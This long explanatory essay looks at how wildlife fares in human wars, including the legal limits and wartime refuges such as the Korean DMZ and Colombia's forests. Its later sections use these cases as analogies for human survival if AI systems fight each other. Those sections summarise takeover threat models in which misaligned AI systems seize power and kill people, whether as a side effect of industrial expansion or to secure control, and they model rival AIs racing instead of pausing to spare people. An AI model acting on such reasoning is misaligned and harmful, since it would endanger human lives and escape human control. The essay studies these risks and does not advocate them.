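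Farmland can also become unusable without being damaged. In June 2026, 448 hectares of Gaza's cropland, about 3% of the total, were both undamaged and open to farmers, according to Farming News' *Gaza Strip*. The figure had been 601 hectares the previous October. Dunyo IA's *Only 3% of Gaza's Farmland Remains Usable* (2026) reports that FAO attributes the fall mainly to restrictions on access. Counting only visibly damaged fields in satellite images would have missed most of that loss.

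### What the treaties prohibit

The war in Vietnam prompted the first treaty on environmental warfare. Besides spraying herbicides, the United States had seeded clouds to prolong the rains over enemy supply routes. In 1976, the UN General Assembly adopted the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD). It forbids member states to harm one another by deliberately manipulating natural processes, if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean several months, or about a season.

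The threshold is fairly low, because any one of the three effects is enough. But the ban covers few methods of war. The negotiators had in mind artificial earthquakes, tidal waves and changes in the weather. Mass spraying of herbicides can fall under the ban if it upsets a region's ecological balance, but it is doubtful whether spilling oil or blowing up a dam manipulates a natural process.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, covers every method of warfare but sets a much higher threshold. Article 35(3) forbids methods that an army intends or can expect to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. The damage must meet all three conditions, and the drafters generally measured "long-term" in decades. Article 55 requires armies to take care to protect the environment from such damage, including damage that would harm the population's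 health or survival, and bans attacks on nature as reprisals.

The Kakhovka breach shows how demanding this test is. The damage was clearly widespread, and most people would call it severe. But the sea's salt content recovers quickly, and willows took over the reservoir bed within months. The case for "long-term" damage would probably depend on the heavy metals, most of which are still in the mud.

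*The environmental health impacts of Russia's war on Ukraine* explains that Article 56 of the same protocol forbids attacks on dams, with very few exceptions, where the released water could cause losses among civilians. This rule does not protect a dam whose collapse would kill only fish. The dam collapsed even though Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the protocol.

The most recent addition is the 27 principles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2022. Like warfare ecology, they cover the periods before, during and after a conflict. Under them, states should designate environmentally important places as protected zones and limit the damage around settlements of displaced people, which might have helped in forests like those around Luo. Some principles restate existing law, but others are only recommendations, and the document is not a treaty.

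### Whether the rules have restrained anyone

Nobody appears to have been punished under the main environmental rules. ENMOD lets a member state complain to the UN Security Council, but no state is known to have done so. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage, but only if the damage is clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. No international court is known to have convicted anyone of this crime.

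Iraq had signed ENMOD without ratifying it, and neither Iraq nor the United States belonged to Protocol I, so the Gulf War was not the ideal test of the law that it appeared to be. The US Defense Department also doubted afterwards that the damage would have met the protocol's threshold. Iraq eventually paid because it had lost the war and the Security Council held it liable for the consequences of invading Kuwait. A UN commission awarded about $5.3 billion for environmental damage and studies of it, and the money helped to restore the coast.

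Successful restraint is harder to see, because there may be no public record when a military lawyer persuades a general to spare a wetland. One visible example is President Ford's 1975 order, which renounced the first use of herbicides in war except to clear vegetation on and around American bases. No army is known to have sprayed herbicides on the scale of Vietnam since. The order was a real limit that a powerful state placed on itself, but the United States gave up little by accepting it, since American troops had stopped fighting in Vietnam in 1973 and the spraying had become a political embarrassment.

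States have been less willing to accept limits that would require them to give up more. When Britain and France joined Protocol I, they declared that its new rules applied only to conventional weapons. This excluded nuclear weapons, which could damage the environment more than anything else in their arsenals.

Even so, Article 35(3) is unusual because it protects nature whether or not people are harmed. It is some evidence that combatants can agree to limit themselves to protect wildlife, which can't vote or fight. But wildlife had advocates in the scientists and voters who objected to herbicide spraying in Vietnam, and governments had to listen to them. AI systems at war would have less reason to adopt such a rule for humans unless at least one powerful system, or someone it answered to, wanted humans to survive.

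## The Korean Demilitarized Zone and other wartime refuges

Danger has sometimes protected wildlife in war by keeping people away, while treaties have seldom protected it. This refuge effect is the most commonly reported benefit in the case studies described earlier. The best-known example is the Korean Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip of land that divides North and South Korea.

### Land that two armies deny each other

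The armistice of July 1953 stopped the fighting in Korea without formally ending the war. It created a buffer zone about 248 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide, centred on the line between the two countries. NASA notes that the armistice bans heavy weapons and large numbers of troops from the zone. But both armies guard its edges with fences and posts, and the ground is full of landmines. Only some soldiers and a few authorised civilians, such as the residents of two villages, may enter.

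South Korea also restricts access to the Civilian Control Zone, a belt of land 5–10 kilometres deep just south of the DMZ. People can farm there with permission from the military.

North and South Korea guard the DMZ to stop each other from advancing, not to protect wildlife, but a hunter or farmer who walked in would face the same mines and guards as an enemy soldier. Neither country can build there, although Seoul is close and developers want land. Kim Seung-ho, who runs the DMZ Ecology Research Institute, told NPR that the area survived "because we can get killed if we go inside" (*In Korean DMZ, Wildlife Thrives. Some Conservationists Worry Peace Could Disrupt It*).

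The two restricted zones are useful to compare because they lie side by side and differ mainly in how strictly the army keeps people out. *Long-Term Land Cover Changes* (2021) compares a 1919 map with later satellite images of the western end of both zones. In 1919, rice paddies covered 30% of the DMZ part and 19% of the civilian part. By the 1980s, both figures were below 10%. Farmers then returned to the civilian part, where paddies reached about 17% by 2017, while the DMZ stayed at 8%. Over the whole period, forest grew from 51% to 60% of the DMZ part and shrank from 45% to 41% of the civilian part.

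The DMZ is poor evidence about how bystanders fare during a war, because its wildlife has had three years of war followed by 73 years of armed stalemate. The war destroyed nearly all the conifers in the western DMZ, and the oaks that replaced them grew after the fighting stopped. If either side had won, there would have been no front line to keep empty, and much of the land would probably be farms or suburbs by now.

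### Why the species totals differ

South Korea's National Institute of Ecology counts 6,168 species in the DMZ area, including 102 of the country's 267 endangered species. *Proposal of a Non-Invasive Research Approach Based on a Comparative Analysis* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) cites a much lower 2025 figure from the same institute of about 4,315 species, or 16.5% of those known in South Korea, on 1.13% of the country's land. The difference does not mean that some 1,850 species have disappeared.

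The two totals probably cover different areas. The institute gives 419 square kilometres for the DMZ, presumably the southern half alone, and 1,557 for the wider area. Kim and colleagues describe the 1.13% of South Korea's land as including the DMZ, but it may cover only the land next to the DMZ. South Korea has about 100,000 square kilometres of land, so 1.13% is roughly 1,130, almost the same as the 1,138 left after subtracting the DMZ from the wider area.

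The percentages don't match either. The Guardian's *'Landmines have become the greatest protectors'* (2025) reports nearly 6,000 species and says the DMZ and its surroundings have more than 30% of the country's plants and animals. If 4,315 species are 16.5% of the national total, that total is about 26,000, and 6,000 would be only 23% of it. The two sources must be using different national lists.

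Older counts depend heavily on where biologists could go. *Status and ecological resource value of the Republic of Korea's De-militarized Zone* (Kim and Cho, 2005) describes a survey from the late 1990s that found 87 species at a few sites in the DMZ and 699 in the civilian area. The gap was mostly due to how little of the DMZ the team saw. The team did not look for insects there, but that accounts for only 114 species of the difference. When plans for a road between the two Koreas gave biologists better access, they recorded 434 species in the DMZ and 497 in the civilian area nearby.

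Some species counts from one zone also appear as counts for the other. A presentation by Won, in *Wildlife and Habitat Conservation of the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ)*, lists 1,194 plants, 201 birds, 52 mammals and 28 reptiles and amphibians as wildlife "of the DMZ". Kim and Cho give the same four numbers for a survey of forests, valleys, rivers and islands in the civilian area.

Biologists have surveyed very little of the DMZ on foot, although nobody seems to know exactly how much. Kim and Cho wrote in 2005 that nobody had yet surveyed it systematically, and that including the northern half would probably add species. Access has not improved much since. In *Vascular flora near the iron fences in South Korea's demilitarized zone* (2023), Bak, Jung and colleagues found 1,051 kinds of plants along the fences and still considered the surveys insufficient. In 2024, tension between the two countries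 limited researchers to a single visit to one trail in the civilian area.

Kim and colleagues therefore collected spider webs, which catch hair and other traces of passing animals. Six webs from that trail contained DNA from 13 vertebrate species. Field surveyors had attributed some droppings to the endangered leopard cat, but a web nearby contained DNA from a domestic cat. The surveyors had probably misidentified the droppings, so other records based on tracks or droppings could also be wrong. The webs also contained DNA from cattle, goats and dogs, so this part of the border area is not pure wilderness.

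Asiatic black bears, Siberian musk deer and red-crowned cranes do all live in the border area for at least part of the year. But a list of species does not show how many animals there are, or how many there would have been without the DMZ. The cranes also depend on people. They spend winter days eating leftover grain in the civilian area's rice fields and return to the DMZ to sleep.

### Fires and mines inside the refuge

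Soldiers set fire to vegetation in the DMZ to keep a clear view of the other side. *Vegetation recovery after man-made fire in the Korean protected demilitarized zone (DMZ)* (Lee, 2016) describes fire as probably the most important human impact there, ahead of barbed wire and tree-cutting for military roads. In 2001, the two Koreas agreed to stop the burning, but NASA's *Korean Demilitarized Zone* reports that fires continued in 2003.

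Estimates of the number of fires vary with the method. *Long-Term Land Cover Changes* uses satellite images to identify at least 28 fires in the western border area over 35 years. *Wildfire Risk Assessment of a Restricted Military–Civilian Interface* (2026) counts 318 places where fires started in and near the western DMZ between 2001 and 2024. It attributes 78 of them (24.5%) to live-fire exercises, but also gives a military share of 56.5%.

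Firefighters can seldom respond quickly to fires in the DMZ. When one broke out in the eastern DMZ in April 2025, South Korea's military warned the North by broadcast that it was sending two helicopters (Bae and Harvey, *South Korean helicopters fight wildfire along heavily armed border with North Korea*). North Korean soldiers had recently been clearing land near the border (NK News, *Wildfire erupts in DMZ amid heightened North Korean troop activity near border*, 2025).

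Repeated fires keep some of the forest young and shrubby, which is presumably bad for animals that need old trees. But the fires may help preserve grassland. Abandoned rice paddies elsewhere in South Korea turn into forest within about a decade, whereas many in the western DMZ have remained grassland for nearly 70 years. Regular flooding probably contributes, since some of this grassland has survived without fires. Farms have replaced most of Korea's riverside wetlands, so this kind of natural grassland is now rare and valuable to wildlife.

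Animals also step on landmines, and the explosions can start fires. The DMZ and its surroundings are the most densely mined area in the world, according to the National Institute of Ecology's *Animals Living in the DMZ*. Nobody knows how many animals the mines kill. A population can still benefit if the mines keep out hunters who would have killed more animals than the mines do.

### Refuges in the middle of a war

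Zimbabwe's elephants are the classic example of wildlife finding refuge during active fighting. The war for control of what was then Rhodesia lasted from 1972 to 1980, much of it in prime wildlife habitat. Hallagan's *Elephants and War in Zimbabwe* reports that poachers stayed away because either government forces or guerrillas might attack them. Surveys in 1979 and 1980 put the elephant population at 43,000 or more, up from perhaps 10,000–13,000 in the 1940s.

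Daskin and Pringle associate the war with "prodigious growth" in elephant numbers, but these figures don't show how much of the growth took place during the war. If the population grew steadily from 11,500 in 1945 to 43,000 in 1980, or about 3.8% a year, there were already about 32,000 elephants when the war began, and nearly two thirds of the increase came before it. Elephants also arrived from Zambia and Mozambique in the mid-20th century. Hallagan's account makes it plausible that the war kept poaching low, but showing how much this mattered would require a count from 1972.

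Low demand probably also helped. Zimbabwe had no well-developed network for selling poached ivory, and sanctions limited exports. In Congo's Okapi Reserve, by contrast, rebel commanders had buyers in Uganda.

In neighbouring Mozambique, war had the opposite effect, as the losses in Gorongosa show. Some elephants fled into Zimbabwe, and Raath's *Elephants on the move in minefields* describes the 720-kilometre border minefield they had to cross. Rhodesian forces had laid it in the 1970s to stop guerrillas. Human refugees tended to know the paths through it.

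The refuge in Zimbabwe also harmed other species. The war had stopped much of the usual wildlife management, and in the Sengwa research area crowded elephants turned closed forest into grass and scrub. Managers decided to kill 392 of the elephants in 1980. By then poaching, mostly of antelope for food, was already increasing again.

Sierra Leone's civil war lasted from 1991 to 2002. *War and deforestation in Sierra Leone* (Burgess, Miguel and Stanton, 2015) used satellite images from around 1990 and 2000 to measure forest in the country's 151 chiefdoms (local administrative areas). Average forest cover fell from about 67% to 58% of the land. After adjusting for roads, mines, population and other differences, chiefdoms where the main rebel group had a base kept about 6 percentage points more forest than the others. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 1 to 11 points.

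The whole difference was in secondary forest, the younger growth that farmers clear and later leave fallow. Old forest hardly changed anywhere, probably because bad roads and the risk of attack made large-scale logging too difficult. Burgess and colleagues suggest that the rebels forced farmers to join them and terrorised others into abandoning their fields. The rebels had no policy of protecting the trees, which were spared because people were suffering.

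The forest around a rebel base may not have been a refuge for animals. The rebels may have shot monkeys for food, which satellite images can't show.

### Colombia's forests after the peace accord

In Colombia, some of the protection was deliberate. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla group, fought the government for five decades. Daskin and Pringle report that militias required people to leave up to 30% of forest standing because it hid fighters, coca crops and weapons smuggling. This gave the guerrillas a reason to protect the forest as long as they were at war.

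After the accord of late 2016, FARC fighters gave up their weapons and left their camps. Daskin and Pringle write that fires in protected areas the rebels had controlled rose by 600% from 2017 to 2018. Scientific American's *From Fog of War to Flames of Peace* describes the same finding as a sixfold increase, which would be a rise of only 500%. Deforestation in three neighbouring parks rose by 69%, to about 130 square kilometres.

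Both of those years came after the accord, so we can learn little from the comparison about what was normal during the war. Mark Cochrane, an ecologist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that peace was a likely cause but that the study needed more data from earlier years. Thor Hanson, the warfare ecologist, thought weather could not explain the increase, because it would have affected land outside the parks just as much.

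A longer comparison supports the link between peace and forest loss. In *Deforestation in Colombian protected areas increased during post-conflict periods*, Clerici, Armenteras and colleagues (2020) found that forest loss in 39 protected areas rose by 177%, from 187 square kilometres in 2013 to 2015 to 517 square kilometres in 2016 to 2018. Loss increased in 31 of the areas. Three neighbouring parks that had been under strict FARC control (Tinigua, Sierra de la Macarena and Cordillera de los Picachos) accounted for 59% of the increase. We would expect this concentration if the guerrillas' departure was the cause, although forest loss also rose by 158% on land within 10 kilometres of the protected areas.

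Much of the cleared land became pasture. Cattle are a cheap way to show that land is in use, which helps people who have seized it keep or sell it. By 2010, farmers and ranchers had already occupied the land legally available to them, so guerrilla territory was the next place to expand, according to *The post-conflict expansion of coca farming and illicit cattle ranching in Colombia*. The state did not send enough police or park staff to replace the guerrillas.

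*The Unintended Impact of Colombia's Covid-19 Lockdown on Forest Fires* reports that Colombia's national deforestation rate fell by 10.1% in 2018 and continued to fall in 2019. But *Scenarios of land use and land cover change in the Colombian Amazon* reports that fires and forest loss in the Amazon region increased from 2017 to 2020, even in protected areas. Deforestation seems not to have slowed on much of the land that FARC had controlled.

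FARC also contributed to forest loss by giving forest land to its supporters and encouraging ranching and coca growing. Former members who rejected the peace accord have since handed out land in and around Tinigua. Daskin and Pringle conclude that the conflict harmed Colombia's forests overall, because people cleared many areas that were good for mining, cattle or coca during the war. An armed group may protect a forest while it needs somewhere to hide, then start clearing it when it needs money or supporters.

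Something similar happened in Peru, though less suddenly. Clerici and colleagues cite research showing that forest loss there rose by 58% five years after the end of the conflict with the Shining Path, another guerrilla group. Government farming incentives and private investment drove the increase.

### When refuges form and how long they last

A refuge forms when danger keeps out people who would do damage and the armed people who remain do little themselves. Humans sheltering between warring AI systems would need the same two conditions. The Korean armies meet both, since they keep everyone else out of the DMZ and don't depend on it for food or income. In the Okapi Reserve and Gorongosa, the fighters hunted the animals themselves or brought hunters with them. Danger alone did not help the animals there, because it kept out rangers as well as farmers.

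The effect on wildlife also depends on where the excluded people go. Suppose 1,000 families abandon farms of 2 hectares each. If they move to a city, 20 square kilometres can start to turn back into forest. If they clear the same area of old forest somewhere else, the country loses old forest and gains scrub. A researcher who looked only at the abandoned farms would report a refuge in both cases.

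When war has displaced people, forest has grown back in some places and been cleared in others. Colombia's war drove millions of people off the land, mostly into cities, and forest grew back on abandoned farms in some districts. In Congo, the bonobo research at Luo suggests that displaced families moved deeper into the forest and cleared it. People fleeing the war and genocide in Rwanda cut down parts of Nyungwe National Park and much of the Gishwati forest reserve.

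Refugees complicate the evidence from Sierra Leone. Burgess and colleagues also compared forest near the border with forest just across it in Guinea, which was at peace. Forest cover rose by 1.3 percentage points on the Sierra Leonean side and fell by 4.4 on the Guinean side. They treat the 5.7-point gap as a minimum for the effect of war, because the war affected Guinea too. But it did so by driving more than 250,000 refugees there, and they needed firewood and farmland. If the refugees caused some of the loss in Guinea, the gap overstates how much forest the war saved. A caption in *Sierra Leone*, a UN environmental assessment (Matthew and Sexton), also links displacement within the country to slash-and-burn farming.

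South Sudan is a more direct test. The geographer Virginia Gorsevski and her colleagues expected forest to have spread during the long war with Sudan, because most villagers had probably fled to refugee camps. Eos' *Does War Influence Forest Growth* reports that satellite images showed a small net gain. One forest shrank during and after the war because the rebel army put no limits on cutting there. Local people told Gorsevski that many refugees had stayed in the camps after the war for the schools and hospitals, which slowed the return of farming and prolonged the war's effect on the forest.

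Refuges usually last only as long as something keeps people out. Sometimes farmers don't come back, as in parts of Chechnya and Nagorno-Karabakh, where most of the abandoned farmland remains unused. A government can also protect the land by law once the danger has passed. Malaysia created Royal Belum State Park on land that it had closed to civilians and industry during hostilities near the Thai border.

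Korea has not yet made that change for the DMZ as a whole. South Korea asked UNESCO to recognise it as a biosphere reserve, but the bid failed in 2012, partly because nearby landowners faced too few limits on what they could build. Periods of better relations have also brought construction. Buildings, roads and other structures grew from 0.03% of the western DMZ in the 1980s to 1.74% in the 2010s, mainly because of roads to a joint industrial area in the North. In the civilian area, their share rose from 0.2% to 7.9%, a figure that includes shaded ginseng fields. Even clearing the landmines, which the two countries began doing together in 2018, would mean digging up the plants above them.

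Relations have since worsened again. The Guardian reports that North Korean soldiers have blown up the last roads connecting the two countries, which makes development in the DMZ less likely for now.

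## Arguments about human survival when AI systems fight each other

The animals of the DMZ survive partly because the two armies give up very little by leaving them alone. Researchers disagree about whether powerful AI systems would give up as little by sparing humans, and a war between the systems could change how much they would have to give up.

### Death as a side effect

In his 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI that did not care about humans at all would still need energy and materials for whatever goals it had. Living things store a lot of energy, and burning them would let the AI think or build faster. Soares recalls that a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same spot, though he says he has not checked this for years.

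Soares argues that an indifferent AI would take energy from both the sun and Earth's plants and animals, even though the sun has vastly more. It would harvest living things as long as they yielded more energy than the harvest used. If it enclosed the sun to collect the light, Earth would freeze and people would die without the AI attacking them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, he said that if AI systems don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

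He also gives a reason an AI might kill people on purpose. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten the first, and killing everyone could be easier than watching everyone. The AI would then want people dead, rather than harming them through indifference, but it would not need to hate them.

Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. He expects humans to be in a similar position once an AI can turn their atoms into something more useful to it.

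All of this assumes that the AI has no concern for humans at all. Soares says he does not try to prove this in the post, and most of the later debate is about whether it is true.

### What sparing humans would cost

Christiano replied in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He mainly objected that Soares had not said how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guessed the gain was between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources.

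In his view, the energy in living things is negligible, and the main drawback of sparing humans is delay. An AI that built industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill many people as a side effect. Keeping Earth livable might slow it down by about a month. Delay matters to an ambitious AI because distant galaxies are gradually moving out of reach. As a rough check, a month is less than one part in 100 billion of ten billion years, so the loss would be tiny.

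Christiano points out that people would spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's yearly income, about $100, on things they hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI with a similarly faint concern for humans would let them live. But a faint wish to see humans dead would also outweigh the resources saved by killing them.

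War between AI systems undermines this reassurance because a few days' delay could greatly affect which of them obtains resources, even though it makes almost no difference to the total they can eventually obtain. Christiano therefore considered conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

He listed two other reasons he thought more likely than pure indifference. An AI might have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn Earth into a giant data centre. Or a fairly weak AI might kill many people while taking over, for instance by carrying out threats meant to make humans back down. Critch and Tsimerman describe a human version of the second problem, in which a robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly pathogen and withholds the vaccine to bargain with. The bargaining fails and most people die.

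### Whether one system would win quickly

Soares answered that he did not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If one system gains such an advantage, any war will be short, and the winner will not need to hurry afterwards.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes between a world with one dominant AI, an "AI-oligopoly" in which a few systems compete in a roughly stable balance, and a world with an almost unlimited number of AI systems. Soares's answer fits the world with one dominant AI, and Christiano's worry best fits the oligopoly. Nobody can yet say which is more likely.

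If Soares is right, humans would avoid a long war between AI systems but then face a winner that he expects not to care about them in the right way. He and Christiano therefore disagree more about what would kill people than about whether people are in danger.

A quick war could also do great harm. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University, tells a fictional story in which an American AI takes over all the country's defence systems on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours, a Chinese AI rates the threat at nearly 100% and attacks. The two systems destroy each other and civilisation collapses, even though neither system can directly harm people. The danger to people comes from a loss of protection, like the weakened enforcement that often accompanies harm to wildlife in human wars.

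### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tried to put numbers on the main causes of death. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so the figures are best read as one informed person's guesses.

Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power, other than through deals with humans that the systems largely keep. All his estimates assume that a takeover has happened. He counts people as dead if the AI, without their informed consent, changes them so drastically that they become someone else.

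| Cause of death | Estimated deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| Killing that helps the AI gain or keep power | About 25% of people on average | 5% |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically changed | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |

The figures for killing during a takeover apply to cases where industrial expansion does not cause extinction.

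Greenblatt reaches the estimate for industrial expansion as follows:

1. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep humans alive.
2. He gives a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%.
3. He gives a 30% chance that the motivation is large, meaning more than a thousandth of what the AI cares about. This lowers the risk in step 2 to about 15%, and 85% of 85% is 72%.
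4. Some AI systems may not want to expand quickly at all, which brings the chance that most people survive this danger to around 75%.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points to the expected share of deaths. He therefore expects about half of all people to die on average, though the possible outcomes range from almost no deaths to extinction. Similarly, Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover in 2023 and an 11% chance that most humans would die because of one, which implies that about half of takeovers would kill most humans.

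In later comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

His exceptions in step 2 matter most for a war. A small motivation to spare humans might not be enough if the AI were very impatient or never acted on such a minor priority. It would also fail if several AI systems were in a huge industrial race that they could not coordinate to stop, and sparing humans required any one of them to give up a substantial share of its resources. Christiano makes essentially the same point about war.

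The headline figures therefore average over cases with and without such a race, and they probably understate the danger during one. If a small motivation no longer protected people during a race but a large one still did, industrial expansion would kill a large share of people in about 70% of cases instead of 25%. Greenblatt does not make this rough adjustment, but it indicates how much his result depends on the AI systems not having to compete.

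He also argues that a larger number of rogue AI systems makes mass death more likely, because at least one of them might benefit from something like a pandemic. A commenter objected that the number hardly matters, since any AI that still has reason to fear humans would gain by killing them. Another worried that each system would want to strike before its rivals, making even a plan as risky as starting a nuclear war more attractive. Greenblatt thought a large nuclear exchange would probably kill fewer than a quarter of people.

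### Slight concern as a safeguard

The result depends heavily on the 85% in step 1. One reader of the Redwood Research notes could not justify more than 10–15%. If we replace 85% with 12% and keep the 15% risk that concern is not enough, industrial expansion kills a large share of people in about 90% of the cases where the AI wants to expand quickly.

Part of the dispute is about what slight concern means. Another commenter compared an AI with slight concern for humans to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, and still give them up for one extra galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he had in mind an AI willing to spend a billionth of its resources on humans however rich it became. People often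 have this kind of concern, and even those who try to do the most good overall would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy.

Greenblatt is right that the two kinds of concern differ, but this makes his assumption more demanding. He has since estimated a chance of about 35% that an AI would care enough about humans, for its own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on them. Most of his remaining optimism comes from trade, in which another power, perhaps an alien civilisation the AI expects to meet, would reward it for keeping humans alive. That is hard to rely on, because nobody knows whether such a power exists or what it would want.

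Soares and Yudkowsky have a different objection. Their book argues that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). An online supplement to the book, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, argues that an AI's other preferences would probably distort any slight concern it had for people. Even humans who want to preserve nature might, if they could, remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony. An AI might similarly preserve an edited version of humanity, or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

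These examples are good reasons to doubt that humans would have a pleasant future, but they are weaker evidence that everyone would die, because people are still alive in several of the supplement's examples.

Any slight concern AI systems have for humans might also fade if the systems compete. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which aligned AI activity benefits humans and self-directed activity harms them. In the model, once AI systems can sustain their growth without human help, alignment can become diluted and eventually disappear. Shocks that reduce the amount of AI also reduce its harmful influence on people. A war that destroyed many machines could therefore bring humans some relief, if people still had food and power.

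### Levin's all-or-nothing forecast

In 2026 Levin, another writer on AI, criticised Greenblatt's estimates for giving too much weight to outcomes between relatively few deaths and near-extinction. He expects one or the other.

His main argument is that humans would fight back. If people learned that machines were about to boil the oceans, they would either stop the AI early or become enough of a threat that it exterminated them. For an AI to kill billions as a side effect and spare the rest, it would need to care just enough to leave the survivors alone but too little to avoid killing the others.

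Levin also argues that societies tend to hold up under strain and then fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of room, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He loosely compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He adds that an AI might not be rational enough to consider how little it would lose by sparing humans, since current systems behave erratically when they defy people.

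He gives three possible outcomes:

- a 29% chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo
- an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people
- a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

These figures cover all cases, including those without a takeover. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die, while Greenblatt expects 50%. We can reproduce the 89% by assuming that takeovers are exactly the 37% of cases with more than 1% of people dead, and that half of humanity dies in the average middle case, which gives (29 + 4) / 37 = 0.89. Under these assumptions, 78% of takeovers end in extinction or a tiny remnant, and none leave nearly everyone alive. Greenblatt thinks a takeover that kills almost no one is quite possible, which seems to explain much of the difference.

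The argument about resistance is a good one, and humans do differ from wildlife here, since hippos could not organise against the rebels of Virunga. But the argument applies best to a single AI that can focus entirely on humans. If two systems are fighting each other, either might have better uses for its weapons than hunting scattered survivors, or might want some humans as allies. Partial losses were common among animals in human wars. The Okapi Reserve lost about half its elephants, and most of the survivors were near the remaining patrols. A middling outcome for humans may likewise require someone to protect them.

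### Two rivals and a 30-day pause

A hypothetical example shows why an AI system could have to give up so much more to spare humans during a war. Suppose two AI systems have equal capacity, meaning their combined factories, computers and energy supplies. Each doubles its capacity every 30 days, and they eventually divide all resources in proportion to capacity, so each gets half if neither pauses.

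Now suppose one system stops growing for 30 days to move people to safety. Its rival doubles in that time, so their capacities are 1 and 2, and the system that paused gets only 1/3.

Fighting may reward an advantage more steeply than this, because the stronger side can destroy some of what the weaker side has. If shares follow the square of capacity, the system that paused gets 1 / (1 + 2²), or 1/5. For a pause of d days and a doubling time of T days, the general formula is:

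share = 1 / (1 + 2^(kd/T))

Here k is 1 if shares are proportional to capacity and 2 if they follow its square. With a doubling time of 30 days, the results are:

| Length of pause | Share if proportional | Share if squared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 2 days | 48.8% | 47.7% |
| 7 days | 46.0% | 42.0% |
| 30 days | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| 90 days | 11.1% | 1.5% |

Greenblatt estimates that by pausing for a month, an AI without rivals would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The system with a rival loses a third of what it would otherwise have had, which is more than 300 million times as much.

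This drastically limits how long an AI with only slight concern for humans could pause. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humans could pause for the whole month if it had no rival. Against an equal rival, with proportional shares, it could pause for less than a hundredth of a second. An AI willing to give up a thousandth, the point at which Greenblatt starts to call the motivation large, could pause for about two hours.

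The effect of a pause depends on its length relative to the time capacity takes to double. Christiano's worry about a couple of days would be exaggerated if capacity doubled every month, because a two-day pause would reduce the share by only about one percentage point. If capacity doubled every two days, the same pause would reduce the share to 1/3.

A head start reduces the loss from pausing by less than we might expect. A system one doubling ahead gets 2/3 of the resources if it keeps going and 1/2 if it pauses for 30 days. A system four doublings ahead drops from 94% to 89%, still a much larger loss than a billionth. If one system won quickly, as Soares expects, the penalty would disappear only once the rival could no longer fight or catch up.

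The example may well overstate how much ground a system would lose by sparing people, since doing so might not require a complete stop. If a system used 1% of its capacity for shelters and otherwise kept pace, its share would fall only from 50% to 49.7%. Greenblatt suggests that an AI could expand at full speed until shelters were easy to build, then slow down only while it moved people into them. He thinks the slowdown would probably last less than a month. Leaving Earth largely intact would probably delay expansion by less than a year, though he allows for up to three. Rival systems might therefore be able to accept the delay from sheltering people but not the longer delay from preserving Earth.

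### How an agreement would remove the penalty

If both systems pause for 30 days, neither falls behind, so each still gets half. The table shows what one system receives under each combination of choices, with shares proportional to capacity.

| | Rival pauses | Rival keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| System pauses | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| System keeps growing | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Without an agreement, the two systems face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing to grow, whatever the other does. Both may keep growing and let people die, even if both would have given up a billionth of their resources to prevent it.

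The agreement has to be enforceable, because a system that broke a mere promise would raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3. If a system caught cheating ends up with 1/3, cheating raises its expected share only when the chance of getting caught is below 50%. The rivals would need to be able to inspect each other's factories and computers, and to punish a cheat before it grew too strong.

The merger in the AI Futures Project scenario is one way to enforce an agreement. The new entity consists of hundreds of thousands of copies of the American and Chinese systems, embedded throughout the Chinese company's operations so that neither can defect. In one reader's description of the ending, humanity survives and keeps Earth while the AI systems take the stars. The reader calls this a "comfortable, stagnant terrarium".

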